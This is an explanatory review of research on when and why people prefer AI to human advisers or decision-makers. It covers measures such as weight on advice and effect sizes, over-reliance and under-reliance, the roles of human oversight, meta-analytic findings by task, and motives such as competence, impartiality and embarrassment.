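# When and why people prefer AI to humans, and what that does to human oversight

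## What does it mean to prefer AI to a human, and how is it measured?

A person prefers AI to a human when, for the same task, they think better of the AI, choose it, or give its advice more weight. People now compare the two for medical diagnoses, forecasts, taxi rides and private conversations, and their preferences differ. A patient deciding whether to have an operation may want a doctor's recommendation, even if a computer would be just as accurate, and the same person may pay extra for a driverless taxi.

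Researchers first studied people's preference for humans. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl presented evidence that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than human experts did, and the experts who heard about it were sceptical. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this pattern "algorithm aversion", which means choosing a human over an algorithm or AI, especially one that performs as well or better. They used "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, so some of the older evidence concerns plain arithmetic that readers today wouldn't call AI. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) named the opposite pattern "algorithm appreciation". They found that people often gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

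Preferring a human to an algorithm isn't always a mistake. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) point out that people use "algorithm aversion" for three situations: the algorithm generally does better than people, people do better, or nobody knows which does better. Preferring the human looks like an error only in the first, and even then the person may care about something besides accuracy, such as making their own decisions. The preference also depends on who the human is. Sunstein and Gaffe note that some people who would not choose an algorithm over a licensed doctor would choose it over a stranger in the street.

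The patient's reasons also matter, because good evidence of an AI's accuracy might change their mind if they think doctors diagnose better, but it would not address a dislike of having a machine decide about their body. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates the belief that algorithms are less able from a dislike of using them. Its participants, who rated answers to economic questions, did not systematically favour the human answers.

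### Attitude, trust, choice and reliance

Studies of preference measure at least four different things, and often merge them.

An attitude is a general view, favourable or not, which researchers usually measure with rating scales or rankings. In *First Impressions* (2026), for example, online shoppers ranked three sources by how much each had helped them decide. Other customers' reviews had an average rank of 1.33 (1 is best), compared with 2.36 for AI summaries. These rankings reflect what shoppers thought had helped them, which may differ from what actually influenced their decisions.

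Trust is a narrower idea, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance means acting on an AI's output, whatever one feels about it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on separating the two, because people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much, or may trust one highly simply because it tends to agree with them.

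Choice means picking one over the other. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income and to say whether an expert or an algorithm should assist them, on a scale from 1 ("definitely the expert") to 7 ("definitely the algorithm"). The descriptions varied how much profit and control each option offered. The average answer across all versions was 3.75, close enough to the midpoint of 4 that chance could explain the difference.

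The difference between preferring a source and using its advice appears to matter a lot. In two studies that Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) report in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict…*, participants forecasting geopolitical events said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. Those preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them. That depended mainly on how far the advice was from their initial belief and how confident the adviser was relative to them. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suspect that some findings in forecasting research contradict each other because one group of studies asked people to choose a source and the other measured how they used advice.

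Preferences can also be stated or revealed. A stated preference is what people say they would choose, as with Schaap and colleagues' investors. A revealed preference is what they choose when the choice has consequences, as when the passenger pays the higher fare. Sunstein and Gaffe cite emerging evidence that people use algorithmic advice more consistently in real judgments than in hypothetical ones, which would mean that surveys overstate aversion to algorithms. Existing research can do little to settle this. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 comparisons between responses to AI and to humans, and only 7 came from real-world settings.

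### Weight on advice

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance quite precisely. The person makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. Then:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, reads advice of 140 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of the 40 units towards the advice, so the weight is 30/40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. A few people overshoot the advice or move away from it, and researchers commonly set those weights to 1 and 0 respectively. If the first guess equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

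Logg and colleagues used this in an experiment with 202 people, who guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Some read that it was the average guess of earlier participants, others that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. The first group gave it a weight of 0.30 and the second 0.45. Since the number was identical, the difference must come from the label. (Both descriptions were true. The "algorithm" was an average, so the result tells us little about how people treat a current chatbot.)

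Neither group gave the advice enough weight. To be accurate, a person should generally give one randomly picked person's opinion a weight of about 0.5, and this advice deserved more because it was the average of 415 people. Such underweighting is normal, as people typically move only 30–35% of the way towards advice. So a low weight on AI advice does not show aversion to AI, because people may only be attached to their own first guess. A fair test compares it with the weight they give the same advice from a human. Results also depend on whose estimate the algorithm's is compared with. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own, instead of another person's.

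The measure also doesn't account for whether the advice was accurate. If the true answer in the worked example was 100, bad advice misled the person whose weight was 0.75.

### Effect sizes, and what they mean as odds

One study uses a seven-point scale, another a yes-or-no choice, a third the weight on advice. To put them side by side, researchers convert each result into an effect size, *d*:

*d* = (average response to AI − average response to humans) / pooled standard deviation

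The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of responses in the two groups. A positive *d* favours AI. If people rate an AI adviser 4.0 and a human adviser 4.3, and the pooled standard deviation is 2, then *d* = −0.3/2 = −0.15.

Most readers will find *d* easier to picture as the probability that a randomly chosen response to AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human. If both sets of responses follow a bell curve with the same spread, the gap between the two responses averages *d* standard deviations and has a spread of √2 standard deviations. The probability is therefore Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

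| *d* | Chance that the response to AI is the more favourable |
|---|---|
| −0.50 | about 36% |
| −0.15 | about 46% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.27 | about 58% |

The overall average in Li and colleagues' pool is −0.15, a slight lean towards humans. The equivalent figure of 46% is not the share of people who prefer AI. The average also doesn't describe any particular task, since single comparisons ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, or roughly 7% to 86% when converted the same way. Attitudes and behaviour had similar averages (−0.12 and −0.17), but Li and colleagues count intentions as behaviour, and similar averages don't show whether the people who like AI are the ones who use it.

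### Relying on AI when it is right, and when it is wrong

Nothing so far has depended on whether the AI was correct, which is what matters most to anyone who cares about the outcome. Taking correctness into account gives four possibilities.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

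Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. An override is any human decision to reject or change what the AI recommended or was about to do. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that a human checker detects and stops.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an AI matches its reliability on the task. Good calibration is only a limited safeguard against the AI's errors. A radiologist who correctly expects the software to be right on 90% of scans is perfectly calibrated, but may have no idea which scans it gets wrong.

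A high acceptance rate does not by itself show that people over-rely on an AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right in two of every three yes-or-no cases and a person who accepts its answer in two of every three. If the person accepts both right answers and rejects the wrong one, every final decision is correct. If they accept the wrong answer and one right one, and reject the other right one, only a third of the decisions are correct. The acceptance rate is 66.7% either way. If the AI made no errors, a person could accept every answer without over-relying on it.

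Acceptance is also a flawed measure of reliance because someone who had already reached the AI's answer alone will "accept" it without having relied on it. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own. To know when the two differ, experimenters have to collect the person's answer before showing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. They can then measure how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

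Researchers disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance on AI. An older view includes every acceptance of a correct answer. A newer view requires the person to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate system would meet the first standard but not the second. They may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence, and the outcomes will look fine until the system makes a mistake.

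Published rates therefore need to be read alongside their denominators. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered questions with help from two AIs, over-reliance was 1.7% and under-reliance was 3.9%. The 1.7% is a share of the cases where the humans were initially right. It leaves out cases where both the team and the AI were wrong and nobody noticed, even though a checker is there to prevent such errors.

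### What a human in the loop is for

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an AI's decision, or can change it, before it takes effect. The obvious purpose is to catch errors, so the person must be able to recognise a wrong output and have the time and authority to stop it.

The arrangement also assigns responsibility. Research on AI-assisted decisions generally assumes, as Raees and Papangelis note, that the human stays in control and answers for the final decision. Having a human in control also gives the people affected by a decision someone to appeal to. A defendant denied bail or an applicant denied a loan may have grounds for appeal that were never in the data, and needs a person who can listen and change the result.

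Human involvement can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A clerk who approves every output is a named person responsible for the decisions, but catches no errors. Careful review does catch errors, but if applicants can't reach the reviewer, nobody hears their appeals. Some apparent algorithm aversion may be a wish for one of these things. For example, a patient who wants a doctor may care more about having someone to question and hold accountable than about getting a better diagnosis.

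Preference also affects oversight through the checker's own attitude to AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse-gas tables. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand and planted errors in them. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Of these, the sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who thought well of AI, though they also rejected more correct figures.

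Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so something else about these people may explain the link. The participants were also online workers reading tables, so the result may not apply to doctors or judges. Still, attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did, on a task with a right answer. More than half of the participants had not taken the survey. They are probably the closest to an ordinary pool of online checkers, and they missed errors at about the same rate as the people who liked AI.

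## In which tasks do people choose AI, and is that changing?

People are most willing to use AI when they think it does a job better than a person would and when the job does not depend on their individual circumstances, as with a sales forecast. They are less willing to use it for moral or private matters, or when it would act by itself instead of advising someone. On average across studies, people slightly prefer humans, and this preference is weaker in recent studies than in older ones. But results vary so much between tasks that some of the best-known experiments appear to contradict each other.

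### Three sets of experiments that seem to disagree

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to play admissions officers at a business school. Participants used the application data of real former students, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how successful each had been, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. First, some participants saw how the model's forecasts for 15 students had turned out, some saw how their own had, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's forecasts or their own for ten new students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

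Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the paper's five studies, 741 participants saw both sets of results before choosing. The model had done better for 83% of them, yet these people were still among the least likely to choose it.

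The pattern held when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. It also held when the task was ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and a human to rank about 17. The model actually got 6 right, and the humans got 2. Although both fell far short of expectations, seeing the results lowered people's confidence only in the model.

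In the "algorithm aversion" studies, people turned away from the model because they watched it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups, who had seen no results, either preferred the model or were indifferent. The name suggests a general dislike of algorithms, and some later papers cite the work that way.

Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments never learned how accurate the algorithm had been. They relied more on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm when guessing how much a person weighed, and also when answering less obviously mathematical questions. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, they gave advice from the "algorithm" a weight of 0.37 and advice from "other participants" a weight of 0.21. When 286 people predicted how much one stranger would enjoy a date with another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers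 also asked 119 academics to predict the outcome of the dating experiment, and on average the academics expected people to favour the human advice.

Logg and colleagues reused the airline task to measure how much less people favor the model when the alternative is their own judgment. The 403 participants had seen no results. When choosing between the model and another participant, 88% bet on the model, compared with 66% when choosing between the model and themselves. So some apparent aversion to algorithms is probably self-confidence. Expertise also reduced reliance on algorithms. Seventy national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts at work, gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had the same algorithmic advice.

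Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, looked at the task itself. They distinguish objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, from subjective ones, which people see as matters of opinion or intuition. In a field experiment they ran online advertisements for advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice the click rates were close, at 1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm. For dating advice they were 2.1% and 0.5%. In separate ratings of trust across many tasks, people favoured the human in 77% of them, according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), which put the same questions to language models. (The models' ratings favoured humans too.)

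How objective a task seems depends partly on its description. Castelo and colleagues asked people to predict a stock index with an algorithm's help. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 among those who read that prices follow numerical indicators, and 0.22 among those who read that feelings and intuition drive them. The difference nearly disappeared when participants also read that algorithms can make art and recognise emotions. Boston University's summary of the research, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, reports a similar result outside the laboratory, where an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice drew more clicks when it claimed that objective data were the best way to choose a partner.

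The two experiments on romance gave people different tasks, which may explain why people gave an algorithm more weight in one and avoided it in the other. Logg and colleagues' participants were guessing a number about strangers, and the human alternative was a crowd of other guessers. Those who saw the advertisements were deciding whom to consult about their own love lives, and the alternative was a human adviser. The table compares the designs.

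| Experiment | What the algorithm competed with | Had people seen it err? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, bonus choice | The participant's own forecasts, or another participant's | Yes, in some groups | Those groups chose the model less often |
| Logg and colleagues, advice | Other participants' guesses | No | The algorithm's advice got more weight |
| Logg and colleagues, bonus choice | Another participant's forecast, or one's own | No | 88% and 66% chose the model |
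| Castelo and colleagues, advertisements | A human adviser | No | Humans well ahead for dating, slightly for finance |

These results are compatible. People can think an algorithm is better than a stranger, about as good as a financial adviser and worse than a matchmaker, and also think less of it in every role after seeing it make a mistake.

### What the pooled studies show

Three meta-analyses published in 2025 pooled such experiments and averaged their effect sizes (*d*).

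*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 comparisons covering 76,142 people. The average effect was −0.21, which corresponds to about a 44% chance that a response to AI is more favourable than a response to a human. The average was −0.27 when AI was compared with an expert, but 0.01, or practically nothing, when it was compared with a non-expert. This helps explain why Logg and colleagues, whose human advisers were mostly other participants, got such different results from researchers whose human alternative was a doctor.

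The average is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14. It is still a poor guide to any particular task, because the underlying effects differ from one comparison to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.50. To predict where a new comparison will fall, one has to go about two of those standard deviations either side of the average:

−0.21 ± 1.97 × 0.50 ≈ −1.20 to 0.78

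The prediction interval runs from about 20% to about 71% in terms of odds. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly one comparison in three favours AI, even though the average favours humans. Knowing which comparisons favour AI is therefore more useful than asking whether people in general are averse to it.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, propose that people prefer AI for a task when they see it as more capable than humans and don't think the task needs personalization, meaning attention to someone's particular situation. They pooled 442 comparisons from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, and had coders rate whether each task met these two conditions. The average effect was 0.27 in favour of AI when a task met both conditions and 0.50 in favour of humans when it didn't.

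According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films, where it may be as good as a person or better, because they want to be treated as individuals. They also resist it for running an experiment with human participants, which needs little personalization, because they doubt that AI can do it well.

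According to the rule, people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans and personalization seems unnecessary. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports averages for each combination of these conditions, excluding eight outliers. Tasks where AI seemed capable but personalization seemed necessary averaged −0.43, and tasks where personalization seemed unnecessary but AI seemed less capable averaged −0.47. Tasks that failed both conditions averaged −0.36, which is no worse than failing one. A company that offers accuracy figures to reluctant patients may therefore leave their concerns about personalization unanswered.

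The rule has exceptions even in the favourable group, where effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.31, so about one comparison in five would still favour humans. More seriously, the ratings of capability and personalization came from coders, who may not have seen the tasks as the participants did. MIT Sloan notes that a recruiter may see CV screening as impersonal while applicants see it as very personal. It isn't obvious whose view should decide how to classify the task. The numbers also depend on the cutoff between "capable" and "not capable". When Qin and colleagues set it at the median rating, the favourable average fell to 0.20, and the average for impersonal tasks beyond AI's perceived ability fell to −0.70. The average still favoured AI in only one of the four groups.

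Castelo and colleagues' distinction between objective and subjective tasks has less support in the pooled data. Zehnle and colleagues found averages of −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a gap that chance could easily explain. Qin and colleagues rated tasks by how much logic and emotion they involve, but the ratings did not identify the tasks where people favour AI. These results don't overturn the original experiments, which changed only the description of a single task, but they suggest that whether a task seems objective matters less than whether AI seems good at it.

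Li and colleagues used 287 comparisons, which covered 119,358 people and averaged −0.15. They also estimated how much each feature of the AI and the task mattered when the other features stayed the same.

| Feature | Estimated change in *d* |
|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | +0.475 |
| AI is general-purpose, not specialised | +0.278 |
| Task involves moral judgment | −0.204 |
| Task involves sensitive personal data | −0.228 |
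| AI acts instead of advising | −0.335 |

If these effects are additive, an AI that acts on sensitive personal data would score 0.56 lower than one that gives advice on something that isn't private.

The preference for AI that advises is one of the better-supported results, because Zehnle and colleagues found something very similar using different categories. In their data, AI with extensive autonomy averaged −0.28 and AI with limited autonomy averaged −0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from no preference. People seem to mind AI much less when a human makes the decision. But Li and colleagues found no clear effect of how much users took part in the system's work, such as by supplying data or adjusting it along the way, so people may want the final say without wanting to do the work that would make it meaningful.

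Perceived capability had the largest effect, but that estimate comes from only the 21 of 287 comparisons that presented the AI as more capable than humans. None of the three teams coded whether people expected AI to be more impartial or less embarrassing to deal with than a person.

### Where the meta-analyses conflict

Findings differ most on robots. Qin and colleagues report that appreciation of AI is stronger for physical robots than for software-only algorithms. But in Zehnle and colleagues' data, people responded worse to robots than to any other kind of AI, with an average response of −0.83, compared with −0.24 for algorithms.

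Both findings may be right. Qin and colleagues' finding concerns appreciation, which in their framework arises only where AI seems capable and personalization unnecessary. People may like robots for those tasks but not for others. Zehnle and colleagues averaged over all kinds of tasks, and only 13 of their 440 comparisons involved robots, so a few unpopular uses could account for much of the result. The two teams also sorted the studies differently. Qin and colleagues divided all AI into tangible robots and intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues sorted it by label into algorithms, assistants, systems and robots. A self-driving car is physical, but few people would call it a robot, so the two analyses might classify it differently. This evidence doesn't establish whether giving AI a body makes people like it more or less.

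Findings on human-likeness are also mixed. Li and colleagues found that AI with a human appearance or manner of speaking scored 0.376 lower than other AI. Zehnle and colleagues found slightly better responses to human-like AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Castelo and colleagues increased people's reliance on an algorithm by making it seem more human, but they did this by describing its abilities, not by giving it a face. The term "human-like" covers systems as different as a chatbot with a human name but no evident understanding and a plain interface that understands what someone means.

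There is more agreement that people's attitudes towards AI are more favourable than their behaviour. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. In Li and colleagues' data, attitudes and behaviour had similar raw averages, but behaviour scored 0.266 lower after they accounted for other differences between the studies. Zehnle and colleagues split attitudes into judgments of competence, which averaged −0.11, and feelings, which averaged −0.31. Behaviour averaged −0.22. People can apparently accept that an AI is competent and still not want to use it.

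However, little of this evidence comes from realistic situations. Of the 440 comparisons in Zehnle and colleagues' pool, 21 (about 5%) took place in the field. In about 12%, participants' answers had real consequences for them, such as a payment. In 90%, participants only read a text, so most of what researchers know about responses to AI is about how people respond to reading about it.

It is unclear whether this exaggerates aversion. Zehnle and colleagues argue that it does and that resistance to AI is often an artefact of research methods. Li and colleagues' results offer some support. Acceptance was 0.36 higher when participants could earn a reward for doing well, and money gives people a reason to set their distaste aside. But the individual comparisons in Zehnle and colleagues' own data are weak evidence. Field studies showed slightly more aversion than other studies (−0.25 against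 −0.21), contrary to their argument, though the difference is far too small and uncertain to mean much. Studies with real consequences showed less aversion than those without (−0.16 against −0.22), but this difference is also within the range of chance. With so few realistic studies, the data can't show whether aversion mostly disappears outside the laboratory.

The three teams' agreement on a small average aversion should also count for less than three independent findings would, because the teams drew on much the same literature. Qin and colleagues' pool, for instance, includes the experiments by Dietvorst, Logg, Castelo and their co-authors that started the argument.

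### Is the preference for humans fading?

The published studies do show a trend. Zehnle and colleagues grouped theirs by date of publication, with these averages:

| Published | All responses | Judgments of competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
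| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the most recent studies, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans, but they still felt slightly worse about it and were slightly less inclined to use it. Aversion stayed much the same through the 2010s and then fell sharply, although the early figures come from few studies, with only 43 comparisons from before 2015.

Li and colleagues estimated the trend as a single slope and found that *d* rose by 0.020 for each later year of publication. At that rate, a gap of 0.150 would close in 0.150/0.020 = 7.5 years, but this figure is best treated as an illustration. The slope has a standard error of 0.009, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.038 a year, and the gap could take anywhere from 4 to more than 60 years to close. The gap is also a plain average over all the studies, old and new, while the slope is estimated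 with the type of AI, the type of task and the study design held constant. Finally, the trend may not continue in a straight line, and it may not stop when it reaches zero.

Even a precise trend across publications would not show that anyone had changed their mind. Each study covers different people, usually questioned once, and a different task. Suppose people's opinions never change, and they score AI at 0.1 for forecasting and −0.5 for moral decisions. If half of the early studies are about forecasting and half are about moral decisions, the average is −0.20. If forecasting later makes up four-fifths of the studies because researchers have become more interested in it, the average rises to −0.02, and aversion almost disappears from the literature although no one's opinion has changed.

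Li and colleagues' method partly guards against this by comparing studies with similar features. But it can only adjust for features that someone coded, and the AI itself is hard to code. A participant who read the word "computer" might have pictured a formula in 2005 and a system that could hold a conversation in 2023. Someone who always wanted the more accurate source could have rejected the formula and accepted the conversational system without changing their attitude to machines. Younger participants may also have replaced older ones, and editors may have become more interested in studies that find appreciation once aversion was a familiar finding.

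The trend is good evidence that recent experiments find less aversion, but much weaker evidence about why. Pooling separate experiments can't show whether individuals change their minds or whether the population is changing. To study individuals, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question over several years. Asking new samples of the public the same question each year would at least show whether the population was changing.

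The data are also older than the meta-analyses' publication dates suggest. Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis includes articles up to 2022 and Zehnle and colleagues' up to 2023, so nearly all the participants answered before or shortly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If perceived capability matters as much as the meta-analyses indicate, people should be more willing to use today's far stronger models for many tasks. They may still want a human for tasks they think need personal attention.

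### Serious decisions and newer evidence

In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred the human.

This seems hard to square with an average of −0.15 or −0.21, but the question described a high-stakes decision that the algorithm would make instead of advising on, and both features count against AI. Making people pick one or the other also counts someone who slightly prefers a human as fully in favour of the human, whereas on a seven-point scale that person moves the average only slightly. If most people had a mild preference for a human, the same opinions could produce both a small average effect and a large majority. The survey also recorded only stated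 preferences, and people might choose differently if the algorithm were quicker, cheaper or the only option that day.

Smaller, more recent experiments show less resistance to AI when people judge what it has produced. In Antoniou's November 2025 experiment, participants evaluated answers to economic questions rather than handing over a decision, and they did not systematically favour human answers. Some of the questions were subjective, and older research suggests that people would prefer humans for those.

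Li and colleagues found that people were less accepting of AI in moral decisions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants made moral judgments and received recommendations from an AI, with or without reasons. Recommendations without reasons had less influence than the alternatives, while those with reasons influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans did. Interviews suggested that participants had worked the AI's arguments into their own thinking. The result is early, and the researchers call for larger and more varied samples. The study also measures something different from the surveys, since a person may insist that a human should make moral decisions and still adopt an AI's reasoning when making one.

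## Why do people come to prefer AI?

Some people prefer AI because they think it will do the job better. Others prefer it because it is cheaper or quicker, because they would be ashamed to tell a person about their problem, or because it lets them get something dishonest done without asking for it outright. Each of these causes has experimental evidence behind it, though some of it is thin, and only some of the causes give a person grounds to expect a better answer. The reason someone chooses an AI matters for oversight because it probably affects whether they check the AI's work.

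### Competence and experience

The pooled studies suggested that people accept AI more readily when it seems more capable than a human. *Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2022) tested this directly in an online survey of about 4,000 people by changing only what they knew about each option's accuracy. Each participant imagined a decision about whether they would get a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. The survey randomly assigned them a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker, gave them information about both, and let them switch.

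Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* reports that 74% of people picked the more accurate option when either the human or the algorithm had a high error rate and the other had a low one. When the two were equally accurate, people split about evenly. When people knew nothing about either option's accuracy, 65% chose the human. Many people apparently assume that humans make fewer mistakes, and drop the assumption when they learn otherwise.

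Outside experiments, people rarely see an error rate, so they have to rely on descriptions. In the six-country survey by Kaiser and colleagues, where a strong majority wanted a human to make serious decisions, a brief description of the algorithm's data cut that majority by 11 percentage points. A brief description of the human's expertise raised it by 3 points. Both together cut it by 8 points, the sum of the two effects. *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023) reports an earlier pilot that also found a large shift towards the algorithm after a description of its data, although participants started out about evenly divided. A description of the data is some evidence of competence, but it doesn't show how often the algorithm is right.

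Past experience with algorithms was associated with a bigger difference in preference. People who reported good past experiences and had read about the data preferred algorithms to humans, the reverse of the usual preference. The survey can't show that using AI caused this reversal, because the researchers didn't assign people's experiences.

People who have used AI may be more likely to prefer it even if using it changed nobody's mind, because those who already preferred it may have been more likely to try it. Suppose 100 people prefer algorithms, 100 prefer humans, and nothing changes their minds. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second have tried an algorithm, then 80% of those with experience prefer algorithms, compared with 20% of those without. People who like AI may also remember their experiences of it more fondly. Or AI may suit their work, in which case their preference is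 sensible but wouldn't carry over to someone with a different job.

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning experience at random. Dietvorst and colleagues did that in their original experiments on algorithm aversion, and found that seeing a model's results made people less willing to use it, even though it usually outperformed them. Experience can evidently make people more or less willing to use AI, and a good deal depends on whether they expected it to be perfect.

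### Impartiality

People who expect a human to be prejudiced against them have a good reason to want an algorithm instead, provided it doesn't share the prejudice. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) tested whether this is why people choose algorithms. Their participants, nearly all students, earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (an intelligence-test puzzle). Each then saw what a randomly matched partner had earned and chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the partners disagreed, one partner's choice was selected at random.

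The human was another participant, who had no stake in the result and was told to be fair. The algorithm used 506 people's answers about what was fair in each situation. For example, when only one partner had earned tokens through effort, 76% of those people would have left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm left them there with a probability of 76%.

To make bias possible, the researchers had everyone pick one of two paintings at the start. In one version, the human decision-maker knew who had picked which painting and could favour people with the same taste. In the other, the choices stayed secret. Participants chose the algorithm 63.9% of the time when bias was possible and 63.3% when it wasn't. Even those who could hope for favouritism, because they shared the decision-maker's taste and their partner didn't, chose the algorithm 63.4% of the time.

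Chugunova and Luhan conclude that impartiality does not explain the preference. That seems right for bias based on taste in paintings, but such bias is a much weaker threat than racism or sexism, and the sample was too small to reliably detect anything less than a medium-sized effect. Participants may instead have preferred the algorithm because it pooled the opinions of hundreds of people, while the alternative was the opinion of one stranger. The researchers doubt this because participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, but a person can trust a crowd more than a stranger without being especially cautious.

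People may also want a decision-maker who is neutral between them and someone else, which isn't quite the same as wanting one without prejudice. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) found across five studies that people were less averse to algorithms when deciding with a partner than when deciding alone. A stronger wish for neutrality accounted for the difference, and people were more likely to use the algorithm when the partners had different goals. Chugunova and Luhan's participants were also dividing money with someone whose interests conflicted with theirs.

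Once the tokens had moved, participants rated each decision for fairness and for their own satisfaction. Although most had chosen the algorithm, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher on both seven-point scales, after the researchers had accounted for what each decision gave them. (The fairness gap is shaky. In an analysis that added people who had been given no choice of decision-maker, it fell to 0.12, which could be chance.)

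The algorithm also handled luck, effort and talent separately, and 13% of its decisions followed no consistent principle of fairness, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions. Participants rated such decisions about 1.4 points lower for fairness, whoever made them. The 10-percentage-point difference would therefore lower the algorithm's average rating by a further 0.10 × 1.4 = 0.14 points.

Participants could consistently choose the algorithm and then like its decisions less, because they chose before they had seen any decision and could only compare what they imagined a human and an algorithm would do. They then rated a particular result, and their ratings depended heavily on whether they had lost tokens and whether the decision made sense. Getting the decision-maker they had asked for did not make them any happier with the outcome. So even if most of a company's customers choose the AI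 option, the company can't assume that they are satisfied with what they get.

### Freedom from judgement

Embarrassment can lead people to prefer an AI adviser even when they consider human advisers more competent. *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, by Vereckey, describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as heavy credit card debt and said whether they would rather explain it to a human or an AI. The cause was either beyond their control, such as unavoidable medical bills, or embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Most people preferred the human, except when the cause was embarrassing. Participants still consistently rated human advisers as more competent.

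Another experiment, with 744 people, varied the embarrassment and the advisers' competence separately. People chose the AI if the problem was embarrassing enough, such as being caught exaggerating their qualifications, or if the AI was skilled enough, even when there was nothing to be embarrassed about. So and colleagues found that the balance between the two factors was a better predictor of whether people would disclose a problem than either factor alone.

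Those choices were hypothetical, but in the third experiment people described a real embarrassing problem of their own and earned more for revealing more. They tried to justify their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% when writing to an AI.

Feeling less judged by an AI may lead to better advice, though it is no reason to think the AI knows more. An adviser can only work with what the client admits. Someone whose computer caught a virus from a pornographic site may invent a more respectable explanation and get the wrong remedy, even from an excellent technician.

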